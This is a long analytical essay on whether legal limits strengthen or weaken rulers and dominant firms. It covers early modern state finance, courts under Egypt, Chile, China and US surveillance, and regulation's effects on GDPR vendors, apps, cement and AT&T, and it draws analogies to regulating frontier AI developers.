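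The pattern is less consistent in individual countries. French revenue per head rose from less than 5 grams in the 1780s to almost 20 by the end of the 1860s, before France met Dincecco's definition of limited government in 1870. It then doubled by 1914. Portugal had limited government but very low revenue, while absolutist Denmark raised about as much per head as Sweden, which had limited government.

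A ruler without effective limits can also borrow a great deal, at least for a while, as King Willem I of the Netherlands did during his reign from 1815 to 1840. His public debt passed 200 per cent of national income, and he used semi-legal methods to hide the state of his finances. When the truth came out in 1839, parliament vetoed his budget, and he gave up the throne.

The evidence that uniform taxes increased revenue is stronger than the evidence that limits on rulers did, because French conquest brought in uniform taxes in several countries, and a state's healthy finances would not have caused a foreign invasion. Limits on rulers mostly came decades later and had domestic origins, so rising revenue or a richer population could have helped bring them about. Dincecco and Katz, in *State Capacity and Long-Run Economic Performance*, found a direct link between fiscal centralisation and economic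 growth, and identified higher tax revenue as one way both reforms affected the economy.

### Kings who offered courts

Older accounts of European states begin with royal justice instead of royal debt. In *On the Medieval Origins of the Modern State* (1970), the historian Joseph Strayer argued that English and French kings won their subjects' loyalty partly by offering them courts. In twelfth-century England, a free man whose lord had thrown him off his land could obtain a writ from Henry II's officials. A local jury then decided whether the eviction was unjust, and if it was, the sheriff returned the land. The king collected fees and fines, and the lord lost some of his power over the tenant.

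French kings took over provinces that already had their own laws. They usually left those laws in place but let people appeal to the royal court in Paris, and anyone who appealed acknowledged the king's authority to decide. Most of these courts limited lords and officials more than they limited the king. Strayer's account therefore supports the idea that reliable law can increase a ruler's authority, but it does not show that the law must also bind the ruler.

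Deborah Boucoyannis goes further in *Kings as Judges* (2021), arguing that lasting parliaments grew where kings were already strong enough to make the most powerful people attend, serve and pay taxes. The more familiar account is that weak kings had to concede parliaments to get money. The English Parliament was also a place where subjects brought petitions for justice, and attending was at first more an obligation than a right. Because great nobles had to attend and pay along with everyone else, they had a reason to join with other groups and demand a say. French kings had less power over their nobles, many of whom escaped taxation, and France's national assembly met only rarely.

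Dincecco's dates fit this order. He traces England's centralised government to the Norman conquest of 1066, six centuries before his date for limited government. The order alone doesn't prove that strong government caused the limits, but it makes it hard to argue that the limits created a strong government from nothing.

Other explanations start from society instead of the king. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) traces the Glorious Revolution to the rise of commercial farming, which produced wealthy landowners who did not depend on royal favours. These landowners could both resist a king and lend to him, so their wealth might explain both the limits on the king and his ability to borrow. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, considers the Bill of Rights of 1689 insignificant. Cox accepts that it mostly repeated Parliament's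 old rights over taxation, but notes that it added a ban on collecting taxes for longer than Parliament had granted them.

If states became strong before they accepted limits, comparing limited and unlimited governments overstates the effect of the limits. The comparison can also understate it. In *Political Institutions and Sovereign Borrowing*, Saiegh models institutions as something governments choose. His model implies that tighter constraints lower the cost of borrowing, and he uses it to explain why earlier studies disagreed. For example, a government that nobody trusts may have the most to gain from adopting a new limit, and a researcher would then find limits and high interest rates together even if the limits were working.

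Boucoyannis's account and North and Weingast's could both be right, because a strong king could have made Parliament possible and Parliament could then have strengthened the state further. But a weak ruler who copied England's limits could not expect the same results. Stasavage doubts that such institutions would have made even France a more credible borrower, given the balance of political forces there.

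Likewise, a rich AI developer can accept strict audits because it can afford them, so its later success would not show that the audits helped. Boucoyannis's argument also suggests comparing the king to a government rather than to a developer. A government that compels the largest AI companies to answer to it is like an English king summoning his nobles, and it may increase its own authority by doing so.

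### Whose cooperation does a developer need?

The English limits worked because the Crown needed money from people who could refuse to provide it. An AI developer needs lenders, customers, skilled engineers, and suppliers of chips and electricity. Any of them could insist on legal safeguards as a condition of cooperating, as England's lenders did.

Cox's formula gives a rough idea of how much such people matter. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, of which $4 billion comes from banks, hospitals and public agencies that insist on independent audits and could cancel within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the income under threat is worth (4 / 1.1) / 20, or about 18 per cent of the total. That is more than the 7 per cent Parliament could threaten under James II, but far less than the 69 per cent under William.

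Parliament's method could also help a regulator. If permission to run a model lapsed every year, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator to keep it, whereas the regulator would have to start a legal fight to take away a permanent licence.

English lenders also obtained protection because the king wanted their money. Most people who paid excise on beer and soap had no vote, and their taxes partly paid the lenders' interest. If an AI developer accepts limits only to win cooperation, those limits will probably suit its investors and largest customers. People who buy nothing from the developer, but whom its models might harm, would need legislators to act for them.

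A developer may not always need the same people. Edward I turned against his old lenders when he found richer ones. A company whose models do much of its research may come to need fewer engineers, and if its profits pay for its data centres, it will need fewer lenders too. The limits that came from depending on these engineers and lenders would then weaken just as the company became more powerful.

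North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army. A developer has no army, so in this respect it should be easier to constrain than a king.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful historical cases would be ones in which outsiders imposed limits on a ruler for reasons unrelated to the state's finances, as French armies imposed uniform taxes. Researchers would also need records of loans that lenders refused, since interest rates exist only for loans that were made.

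Another approach is to see how lenders react on the date of each reform. Sussman and Yafeh (2000), in *Institutions, reforms and country risk lessons from Japanese government debt*, did this for Japanese bonds that traded in London between 1870 and 1914. Lenders did not respond immediately to most new institutions. Japan's adoption of the gold standard, a monetary rule that foreign investors understood well, reduced the risk they saw in its bonds, and its victory over Russia improved its ability to borrow. Lenders may need years to learn whether a new institution works, so this test can miss slow gains in trust.

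The American state laws on frontier AI will allow a similar test as more of their duties take effect. Researchers could compare developers that the laws cover with slightly smaller ones that they exempt, before and after each duty begins. If legal limits create trust, the covered companies should then begin to borrow on better terms and win more contracts from cautious customers. If strength comes first, they should already have had these advantages. But there are so few companies to compare that one serious accident or one unusually good model could hide the effect of the law.

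## Do courts restrain rulers who could ignore them?

English kings after 1688 obeyed Parliament largely because it could cut off their money. Courts control neither money nor soldiers, so a government that loses a case can often ignore the ruling. Yet many governments have obeyed courts that they set up and could have abolished. Scholars disagree about why, and about whether obedience made those governments weaker or more secure.

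### The gallows and the gentry

Between 1688 and 1820, the number of English statutes that carried the death penalty rose from about 50 to more than 200, and almost all of them protected property. Executions did not rise with them. London and Middlesex hanged an average of 33 people a year in the second half of the eighteenth century, down from 140 in the early seventeenth. Hay argued in *Property, Authority and the Criminal Law* (1975) that the landowners who controlled Parliament had good reason to want both harsh laws and frequent pardons, because the combination kept the poor obedient.

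Hay divided the law's hold on the public into majesty, justice and mercy. Judges came to county towns twice a year with trumpeters and an armed escort, and put on a black cap to pronounce a death sentence. In court they applied the rules so strictly that a prosecution could fail because the charge described a man as a "farmer" instead of a "yeoman". In 1760 the authorities hanged Lord Ferrers for killing his steward, and defenders of the law cited his case for decades as proof that it treated rich and poor alike. About half of the people condemned to death were not hanged, and their best hope of mercy was a petition from someone powerful. Since victims also decided whether to prosecute, a labourer who stole from his employer might end up owing that employer his life.

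Hay concluded that the criminal law, more than any other institution, let a small class govern England without a police force or a large army. He admitted that most of his evidence came from the rulers, who may have mistaken feigned gratitude for real gratitude. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Hay and his fellow historians had missed how precarious order was, citing the smuggling gangs that terrorised the Sussex coast. If the reviewer is right, either the law persuaded fewer people than Hay thought, or the gentry needed it even more because they had few other ways to keep order.

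Hay's collaborator E. P. Thompson studied one of the harshest of these statutes in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). The Black Act of 1723 extended the death penalty to deer stealing, tree cutting and other acts by rebels who blackened their faces as a disguise. Many of them believed they had an old right to use the forests and commons that landowners were taking over. Thompson thought the Act thoroughly unjust, but ended his book by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good", which dismayed many of his fellow Marxists.

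*An Unqualified Human Good* (Cole 2001) sets out Thompson's reasoning. The gentry wanted people to accept the law as fair, but "if the law is evidently partial and unjust, then it will mask nothing". The courts therefore had to follow their own rules, and the gentry sometimes lost. Small tenants occasionally won cases about their land by citing sixteenth-century precedents. The rulers had become "prisoners of their own rhetoric". Charles Black made a similar point about the Supreme Court's power to legitimise laws, but Thompson was interested in how the need to persuade constrained the rulers.

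Hay and Thompson largely agree on how the law persuaded people, but differ over whether the gentry had to give up much in return. They gave up little by granting pardons, because they chose whom to save. But in 1794 a London jury acquitted the leaders of a radical society whom the government had charged with treason. Conservatives later praised the verdict as proof of English justice, but ministers had wanted convictions. On this point the evidence supports Thompson, although the acquittals came too late to help people already hanged under the Black Act.

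### Egypt's court for investors

Gamal Abdel Nasser's government had nationalised almost all of Egypt's private sector by the mid-1960s. His successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted investors back and promised in a new constitution and two statutes to respect their property, but few believed him. According to Moustafa's *Law versus the State* (2003), foreign direct investment came to only $442 million over the 1970s. Investors also preferred hotels and services to factories, which take longer to pay for themselves and would be a bigger loss if the state seized them. By 1979, debt payments took 51 per cent of Egypt's export earnings.

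That year Sadat created the Supreme Constitutional Court. He could not dismiss its judges, and in practice they chose new members themselves. The prime minister at the time and one of the lawyers who drafted the plan both told Moustafa that the purpose was to reassure investors. Their testimony is good evidence of Sadat's motive, but not of how much investment the court attracted.

The government also gained political cover. In 1997 the court struck down rules that let tenants sublet their homes or pass on their leases. These rulings helped dismantle Nasser's socialist policies, and the government could tell angry tenants that it was only obeying judges.

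In return, the government had to accept major defeats in court. The court ruled the national election laws unconstitutional in 1987 and 1990, and both times the government had to dissolve parliament and hold new elections. By 1995, 10 of the 13 opposition parties had gained legal status through court rulings, mostly from the administrative courts. By 1998, 92 petitions against parts of the sales tax law were pending before the court, and the justice minister estimated that rulings against that law could cost the state up to $2.3 billion.

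The court lasted partly because its judges avoided challenging how the government tried its opponents. They upheld the emergency courts used for those trials, and for over a decade they put off deciding whether the government could send civilians to military courts. President Hosni Mubarak, who succeeded Sadat in 1981, could tolerate losing cases about elections as long as he could jail his most dangerous critics by other means.

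In July 2000 Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court ordered judges to supervise every polling station. Voting that autumn was clean inside the stations, but outside them police arrested opposition supporters and blocked the roads. The opposition still won more seats than at any election since 1990. Mubarak then praised judicial supervision on television as a step towards democracy, although he was already preparing to bring the court under control.

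Mubarak first moved against the allies of Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court. Human rights groups brought many of the cases and publicised attacks on the court, but they depended on money from abroad. The government restricted foreign donations and prosecuted activists who accepted them, including Saad Eddin Ibrahim, who was sentenced to seven years in prison. By the time the chief justice retired in late 2001, few organisations could still mount a campaign. Mubarak replaced him with a senior justice ministry official who had drafted much of the government's repressive legislation, and the new chief justice announced that he would increase the number of judges by half.

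*This Country has Laws* (Khalil 2024) describes a later dispute between Egypt's courts and its president. In 2016 President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government agreed to hand two Red Sea islands to Saudi Arabia. Several courts annulled the agreement and crowds protested, but parliament approved it anyway. The Supreme Constitutional Court, which Sadat had created to make his promises believable, then suspended the other courts' verdicts. Judges who had ruled against the president soon lost their posts or promotions.

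### A junta that lost its own vote

The armed forces seized power in Chile in September 1973, and General Augusto Pinochet, the army's commander, became president. In 1980 the junta introduced a constitution under which Chileans would vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should rule for another eight years. The junta nominated Pinochet, but about 56 per cent of voters rejected him, and he gave up the presidency in March 1990.

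Barros (2002), in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, used the verbatim minutes of the junta's secret meetings to argue that Pinochet never had the total control that most accounts attribute to him. If he had, it would be hard to see why he held the vote or accepted the result. The navy and air force had their own commanders, who sat with him in the junta, which could pass laws only unanimously. When Pinochet tried to take over the junta's legislative power, the other commanders stopped him. The 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended this conflict, and he could not change it without them.

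The same officers faced no legal limit when they agreed with one another. Chile's Supreme Court kept its formal power to review laws, and families could still ask judges to protect prisoners, but the judiciary did not stop the mass repression that followed the coup. Chile had courts throughout the dictatorship, but Pinochet was restrained by his need to keep the other commanders on his side.

A new constitutional court made this need more useful. Verdugo (2021), in *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It*, offers a simple account of when a ruler will obey. Let L be what the ruler loses by complying with a judgment and D what he would lose by defying it, for instance by splitting his supporters. He complies if

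D > L.

In an important case, judges can do little to reduce what a ruler loses by obeying them, but they can increase what the ruler loses by defying them. In 1985, Chile's constitutional court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal had to be operating before the 1988 vote. The junta had planned to start it later, but defying the ruling would have meant discrediting the constitution on which it based its claim to govern. On the night of the vote, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that Pinochet had lost before the government admitted it.

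The constitution also benefited the officers by settling a quarrel that could have broken up the junta and helping them stay in power for sixteen and a half years. They presumably also expected to win the 1988 vote. Rinke and Kressel (2022), in *How Augusto Pinochet's Constitution Came into Existence*, think its original purpose was to prolong the dictatorship indefinitely. It failed at that and led to Pinochet's loss of the presidency, but it entrenched much of what he had built. After the vote, parties from left to right accepted the need for reform, and the interior minister announced talks by late December, as a later chapter of *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* recounts. Yet an amended version still governed Chile in 2022, and Pinochet himself remained head of the army until 1998.

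### China and rule by law

China's leaders have improved many of their courts without letting any of them overrule the Communist Party. Yuhua Wang's *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* (2015) attributes this to local officials' need for investors who lack personal connections. A business owner who knows the right official can settle a dispute with a telephone call, but an investor without such contacts has to rely on judges and may take the money elsewhere if the judges are corrupt. Wang compared investors from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, who could often use personal connections, with other foreign investors, who mostly could not. Courts tended to be better funded and less corrupt where the second group mattered more. Those investors may also have chosen places where the courts already worked well, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference they caused.

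China's courts improved mostly in commercial cases. In July 2015 the police detained or questioned some 300 human rights lawyers and activists, who, unlike investors, could not put pressure on the government by withdrawing their money.

Taisu Zhang and Tom Ginsburg argued in *China's Turn Toward Law* (2019) that China's leadership was relying on law more while it concentrated power, although many observers thought President Xi Jinping was abandoning law altogether. The leadership moved control of local courts' budgets and appointments up to the provinces, and from 2015 it required courts to register lawsuits that they might once have turned away. County officials then found it harder to tell judges what to do. Beijing gained a check on officials it struggled to supervise, much as Bodin's king learned about his agents from the Estates. It also gained the approval of citizens who wanted disputes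 settled by rules. The reforms mainly constrained local officials. When Xi wanted to stay in office beyond two terms, the legislature followed the proper procedure and amended the constitution in 2018 to remove the limit.

Political scientists use the term "rule by law" for cases where a ruler uses legal forms to govern others without being bound by them. Under the rule of law, the ruler can also lose in court. A government may practise both at once. The Chilean junta ruled civilians by law while its own members were bound by rules that none of them could change alone. Egypt moved from the rule of law towards rule by law, since Mubarak lost important cases in the 1990s and Sisi had a court that would overturn rulings against him. A study of whether law restrains a government therefore has to identify whom it restrains and in what kind of case.

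### American surveillance after 2001

A president of the United States, a country with strong courts, ignored one of them for five years. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, has had to approve national security wiretaps inside the country. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls without the court's approval. In March 2004 lawyers in the Justice Department refused to certify part of the surveillance as lawful, and several senior officials prepared to resign. Bush then changed the programme. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, the court began to supervise it in 2007, and in 2008 Congress passed a statute authorising a version of it.

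Jack Goldsmith, one of the lawyers who objected, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that judges, journalists, inspectors and government lawyers checked the presidency after 2001 more than most people realised, and that their checks made its powers easier to defend. In 2006, the Supreme Court ruled that Bush's military commissions for terrorism suspects were unlawful, and Congress authorised new ones less than four months later. Barack Obama had criticised many of Bush's policies, but as president he kept military detention, a revised form of the commissions and much of the surveillance. By then Congress and the courts had backed these policies, so it was harder to call them one man's seizure of power.

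In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that most laws that supposedly limit a president are too vague, or have too many emergency exceptions, to stop a determined one, and that judges usually defer to the president in a crisis. In their view, elections and public opinion are the main restraints. A president may also accept an outside check because he needs people to believe him.

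The confrontation of 2004 supports parts of both accounts. Bush could have kept the whole programme and let the officials resign, but their resignations would have caused a scandal in an election year, so he had a political reason to back down. The lawyers, though, objected because they had concluded that the surveillance was illegal. Without the statute, they would have had little reason to resign together, or a much weaker public explanation if they did.

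The surveillance court approved more than 99.9 per cent of applications from 1979 to 2012, rejecting about a dozen of some 33,900. It is hard to tell from this rate whether the court is a rubber stamp, because the government decides what to submit. Suppose officials consider 1,000 wiretaps, of which 100 are poorly justified. If they expect a strict court, they might drop 95 of the weak ones and submit the other 905. The court then rejects the 5 remaining weak ones and approves 99.4 per cent. If they expect a lax court, they might submit all 1,000, of which the court rejects only 5 and approves 99.5 per cent. The approval rates are almost the same, although the strict court has prevented 100 poorly justified wiretaps and the lax one has prevented 5.

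A count of changes is more informative. The court's presiding judge told the Senate that it had brought about substantive changes to 24 per cent of the applications it handled in three months of 2013. In 2017, when the published figures were more detailed, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Granted as submitted | 1,147 |
| Granted with modifications | 391 |
| Denied in part | 50 |
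| Denied in full | 26 |

The court thus changed or refused 29 per cent of what it received. That figure doesn't show whether the changes mattered, or whether the court approved things it should have refused. From 2006 it repeatedly let the NSA collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, after hearing only the government's side. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked this in 2013, civil liberties lawyers could argue against the programme in an ordinary appeals court, which decided in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it.

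Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had run the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, noticed a different problem at the NSA. By 2013 the agency had about 300 compliance staff, who seem to have taken their work seriously. In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015), she argues that they and the agency's lawyers asked whether a programme was legal, while hardly anyone had the job of asking whether it was worth the intrusion. The court's approval also reassured politicians who might otherwise have asked that question. The agency appointed its first civil liberties and privacy officer only after Snowden's leak.

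The same thing could happen in an AI company. Its staff might work hard to pass every test the law requires while nobody is responsible for asking whether to build the model at all. Legislators and customers would see that the company had fully obeyed the law and would probably trust it more, even though the law had not changed its most important decision.

### Support that a ruler cannot cheaply remove

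In most of these cases, a limit held when the people enforcing it had support that the ruler could not easily remove. Pinochet could not dismiss the head of the navy without risking a split in the armed forces. Bush could replace his lawyers, but he could not stop them from explaining themselves to Congress and the newspapers. In China, foreign investors could protect fair commercial courts by threatening to leave, but had no reason to do the same for dissidents. Egyptian judges were brave, but the government could disable the groups that defended them just by banning foreign funding.

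In Verdugo's terms, a court can keep restraining a ruler only if D, the harm he would suffer by defying it, stays high. Sadat badly needed investors in 1979, so defying the court then would have done him serious harm. By the late 1990s, Mubarak's economic reforms had slowed and he needed the court's help less, while its political rulings were hurting him more. He also lowered D by weakening the court's allies. De Jasay's objection that a government can always remove its own restraints therefore fits Egypt better than Chile, where several officers would have had to act together to remove them.

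This argument risks being circular. If support counts as hard to remove only because the ruler failed to remove it, no case could prove the condition wrong. The condition is useful only if an observer could have judged beforehand how hard the support was to remove. In Chile an observer could have done so, because the three armed services had separate commands long before the coup. In Egypt an observer could have seen that groups funded from abroad were vulnerable. The American lawyers are a harder case, since nobody knew in advance how many would resign.

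Thompson described a case that seems not to fit this explanation, because no rival commander or foreign investor forced the rulers to obey the law. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, radicals used the gentry's own language of rights against them. The rulers could have abandoned legality and governed by force, but Thompson wrote that "they surrendered to the law" because the alternative would have destroyed their self-image and 150 years of constitutional tradition.

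Part of the explanation may be that force was hard to use. Hay's gentry had no police, and most Englishmen disliked standing armies. But Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815 and had far more soldiers than usual. The rulers' surrender to the law was also incomplete, since Parliament suspended protections against imprisonment without trial in 1794 and restricted public meetings a year later. Still, ministers bothered to pass statutes and accepted jury verdicts they hated. Their belief in the law probably restrained them when nobody else could have, so courts do not always need outside support.

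AI developers and their regulators have no such tradition. A regulator of frontier AI will depend much more on support that a company cannot take away, such as its own budget and staff, evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays, and courts that outsiders can use. In Egypt, Mubarak left the Supreme Constitutional Court's legal powers almost intact and targeted the people who brought it cases. An AI statute could likewise stay unchanged while evaluators lost their access to the models and whistleblowers lost their jobs. The Egyptian case suggests that such losses would be early signs of trouble.

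## What regulation did to dominant firms in other industries

Economists can measure a law's effect on companies more precisely than historians can measure its effect on rulers. There are more companies to compare, they keep records of prices and customers, and a new rule often applies to all of them on the same day. In several industries, large firms gained relative to small ones after such a rule took effect, although some of the gains were brief and others are disputed.

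### Websites and their suppliers

The European Union began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 25 May 2018. The law covers companies anywhere that handle the personal data of people living in the EU, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. It put pressure on websites' dealings with their vendors, the outside companies that sell a site's advertising space, host its videos or count its visitors, because vendors usually receive data about each visitor.

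*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the vendors used by 27,303 popular websites before and after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in May 2018. The researchers scanned the sites 14 times between 23 May and 3 December, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so it is hard to attribute to anything but the GDPR.

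To find out whether large vendors lost as much as small ones, the study used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100.

| Type of vendor | Index before the GDPR | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
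| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |

A vendor's share here means its share of all links between sites and vendors, so it can rise even if the vendor gains no customers. Suppose one vendor serves 100 sites and four others serve 50 each, which gives an index of 2,222. If each small vendor loses 10 sites and the large one loses none, the index rises by 9 per cent to 2,426.

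Google benefited in roughly this way. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Among vendors that neither Google nor Facebook owned, concentration fell by 6 per cent.

The argument about fixed costs does not explain this well, because few vendors can have gone out of business within a week. Instead, websites chose to drop the smaller ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors offered a better product or seemed less likely to get a website into legal trouble. The second reason would fit Holmes's theory, since the law would have made customers value a trusted supplier. But Google may not have deserved that trust, since the French regulator fined it €100 million in December 2020 over its use of cookies, the small files that identify a visitor's browser.

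By December 2018 the average site used as many vendors as it had before the GDPR, and of the four largest vendor categories only advertising remained more concentrated than before. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites risked little by returning to their old vendors. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 per cent a year, and might have reached 15 per site without the law. Johnson and colleagues could not separate these influences because they had no unaffected websites for comparison. Even sites outside Europe changed how they treated European visitors. The study's figures for the first week are therefore much more reliable than those for December, and neither set measures what a strictly enforced GDPR would have done.

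The size of the threatened fine seems to have mattered too. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. If a site earns 5 per cent of its revenue in Europe, a fine of 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue would equal 80 per cent of its annual European revenue.

### Apps that vanished from Google's store

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on phone apps. The researchers tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent after the GDPR took effect.

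The apps that left had accounted for only about 3 per cent of use, so few people can have missed them. The apps that never appeared matter more if nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, because some of them might have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that many of the missing apps would have succeeded. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how readily people substitute one app for another to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

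Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought Google was a more likely cause of the app exits than the GDPR. In December 2017 the company had announced that it would remove outdated apps, which it had never done on a large scale. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store fell much less.

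The critics are probably right about many of the exits, although apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely as others to leave in the first quarter. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store. They also surveyed 650 German app developers, of whom one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. But entry had begun to fall before May 2018, either because developers anticipated the law or perhaps because the boom in apps was ending anyway. Janßen and colleagues did not measure whether the biggest app companies gained, so their evidence is more about barriers to entry than dominance.

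### New cement plants and old ones

Cement costs so much to transport that over 80 per cent of it travels less than 200 miles, and a typical American plant has only a few competitors. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, to require operating permits for existing plants. Companies building new plants also had to pay for environmental studies and tests, which people in the industry estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million. The cost of making a ton of cement hardly changed in the meantime, because the government took 12 years to finish the new emission limits.

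*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) covers the industry from 1980 to 1999. Firms entered local markets 15 times before the amendments and four times afterwards. Ryan estimated the cost of entry from this behaviour, reasoning that entry must be expensive if a market looks profitable and nobody enters it. His estimate of the average cost rose by 22 per cent, from $183 million to $223 million.

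Ryan then simulated a typical market with two established firms and two that might enter. With the higher entry cost, all four firms were active 40 per cent less often, and cement cost about 2 per cent more. The larger established firm's long-run profit rose by $33 million, or 6 per cent, which was several times the cost of its own permit. When he simulated a market with no established firms, average profits fell because every firm had to pay the higher entry cost. The law therefore helped established firms even though they had to comply with it.

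Ryan estimates that entry costs rose by about $40 million, at least four times the price of the tests. Delay and legal uncertainty could account for part of the difference, but his estimate would also include anything else that discouraged builders after 1990. He estimates that buyers and producers together lost at least $810 million, not counting the benefits of cleaner air.

### Why a fair regulator may favour familiar firms

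Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used trends in British drug research to separate the effect of American regulation from a general slowdown in discovery. Smaller American companies' research productivity collapsed. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and the sales they gained from weaker competition apparently more than made up for it. Britain is an imperfect comparison because it set up its own committee on drug safety in 1963. If that committee slowed British research, the effect of American regulation was larger than Thomas estimated.

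Results like these suggest capture but do not prove it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that has no favourites and learns about each product's dangers from tests. Established firms in the model still tend to get faster approval, partly because the regulator knows more about them at the start.

A simpler rule than Carpenter's illustrates this. Suppose the regulator approves a product once its uncertainty about the danger, measured as a variance, has fallen to 0.5. If the uncertainty is v at the start, then after t months of tests it is

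1 / (1/v + t/12).

For a company the regulator has never dealt with, v might be 4, and the product would need 21 months of tests. For a familiar company, v might be 1, and 12 months would be enough.

In Carpenter's model, familiarity can help even a firm with a worse safety record than average, because the regulator knows what to expect from it. Delay also hurts a start-up more than an established firm, because the start-up may have nothing else to sell. An AI regulator that had already examined ten of Anthropic's models would probably judge the eleventh faster than a newcomer's first, even if nobody had lobbied for it.

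### Which firms spend the most on compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms did not spend the largest share of their wage bills on compliance, as they would have if compliance were mostly a fixed cost. Trebbi and his colleagues rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applied the ratings to wage records from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined it.

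For a given wage bill, firms with around 500 employees spent the most on compliance, 47 per cent more than the smallest firms and 18 per cent more than the largest. Small firms spend less because many rules exempt them, and large firms spend less because they can give the work to specialists, who do it more cheaply. A growing company thus loses its exemptions before it can afford many specialists, which is also when it might start to threaten the leaders.

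Trebbi and colleagues counted only what existing firms spend, and did not separate the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. Their data relied on wage bills, so cement plants that were never built could not appear in it. Low spending by small firms is therefore compatible with Ryan's finding that a rule kept new firms out.

Regulation does not seem to explain why Americans start fewer businesses than they used to. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) used a database that estimates how much federal regulation applies to each industry from the text of the rules. They compared these estimates with the rates at which workplaces opened and firms created or cut jobs, and found that growth in regulation could not explain the long decline. *Is Entrepreneurship in Decline?* reports that more than half of industries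 received fewer than 354 federal restrictions between 1998 and 2012, while the top 5 per cent were subject to more than 16,000. Yet job creation was, if anything, slightly higher in the heavily regulated industries.

*Regulating Away Competition* (Bailey and Thomas, 2017) used the same database and reached the opposite conclusion, that more regulation was associated with fewer new firms. The result therefore depends partly on the statistical method. Counting restrictions also gives a trivial rule the same weight as a crippling one.

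In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimate that the rules American companies must follow once they sell shares to the public cost the median company a total of 4.1 per cent of its market value. Yet they found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies. A rule can evidently be expensive without being the main reason an economy has fewer new or independent firms. But these results are averages across the economy, and they could hide a large effect in a single industry such as frontier AI.

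### The Bell System

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone network, known as the Bell System, for much of the twentieth century. Regulation at first helped protect its monopoly, but antitrust law later broke up the company.

After Bell's original patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies opened. By 1907 they served almost half of the country's telephones. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president that year, bought many of the independents. He also welcomed regulation, arguing in the company's annual reports that the country needed a single telephone system under public control instead of competing ones.

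By 1913 AT&T faced an antitrust case. That December one of its vice-presidents, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general a letter with three main promises. AT&T would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines. These promises, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, restricted AT&T, but the company kept the local networks it already owned. It also did not have to connect local calls to a competitor's network in the same town, so people there still had a reason to choose the larger network.

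In 1921 Congress ended the restriction on purchases by allowing AT&T to buy competitors with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator. Thierer (1994), in *Unnatural Monopoly*, counted 274 requests over the next 13 years, of which the commission approved 271. State commissions controlled telephone rates, but many also considered a second network wasteful. By the time Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934, Bell had about four fifths of the country's telephones.

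The FCC protected Bell even from the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Bell forbade its customers to use one. The FCC sided with Bell in 1955, but a court overruled the FCC the following year.

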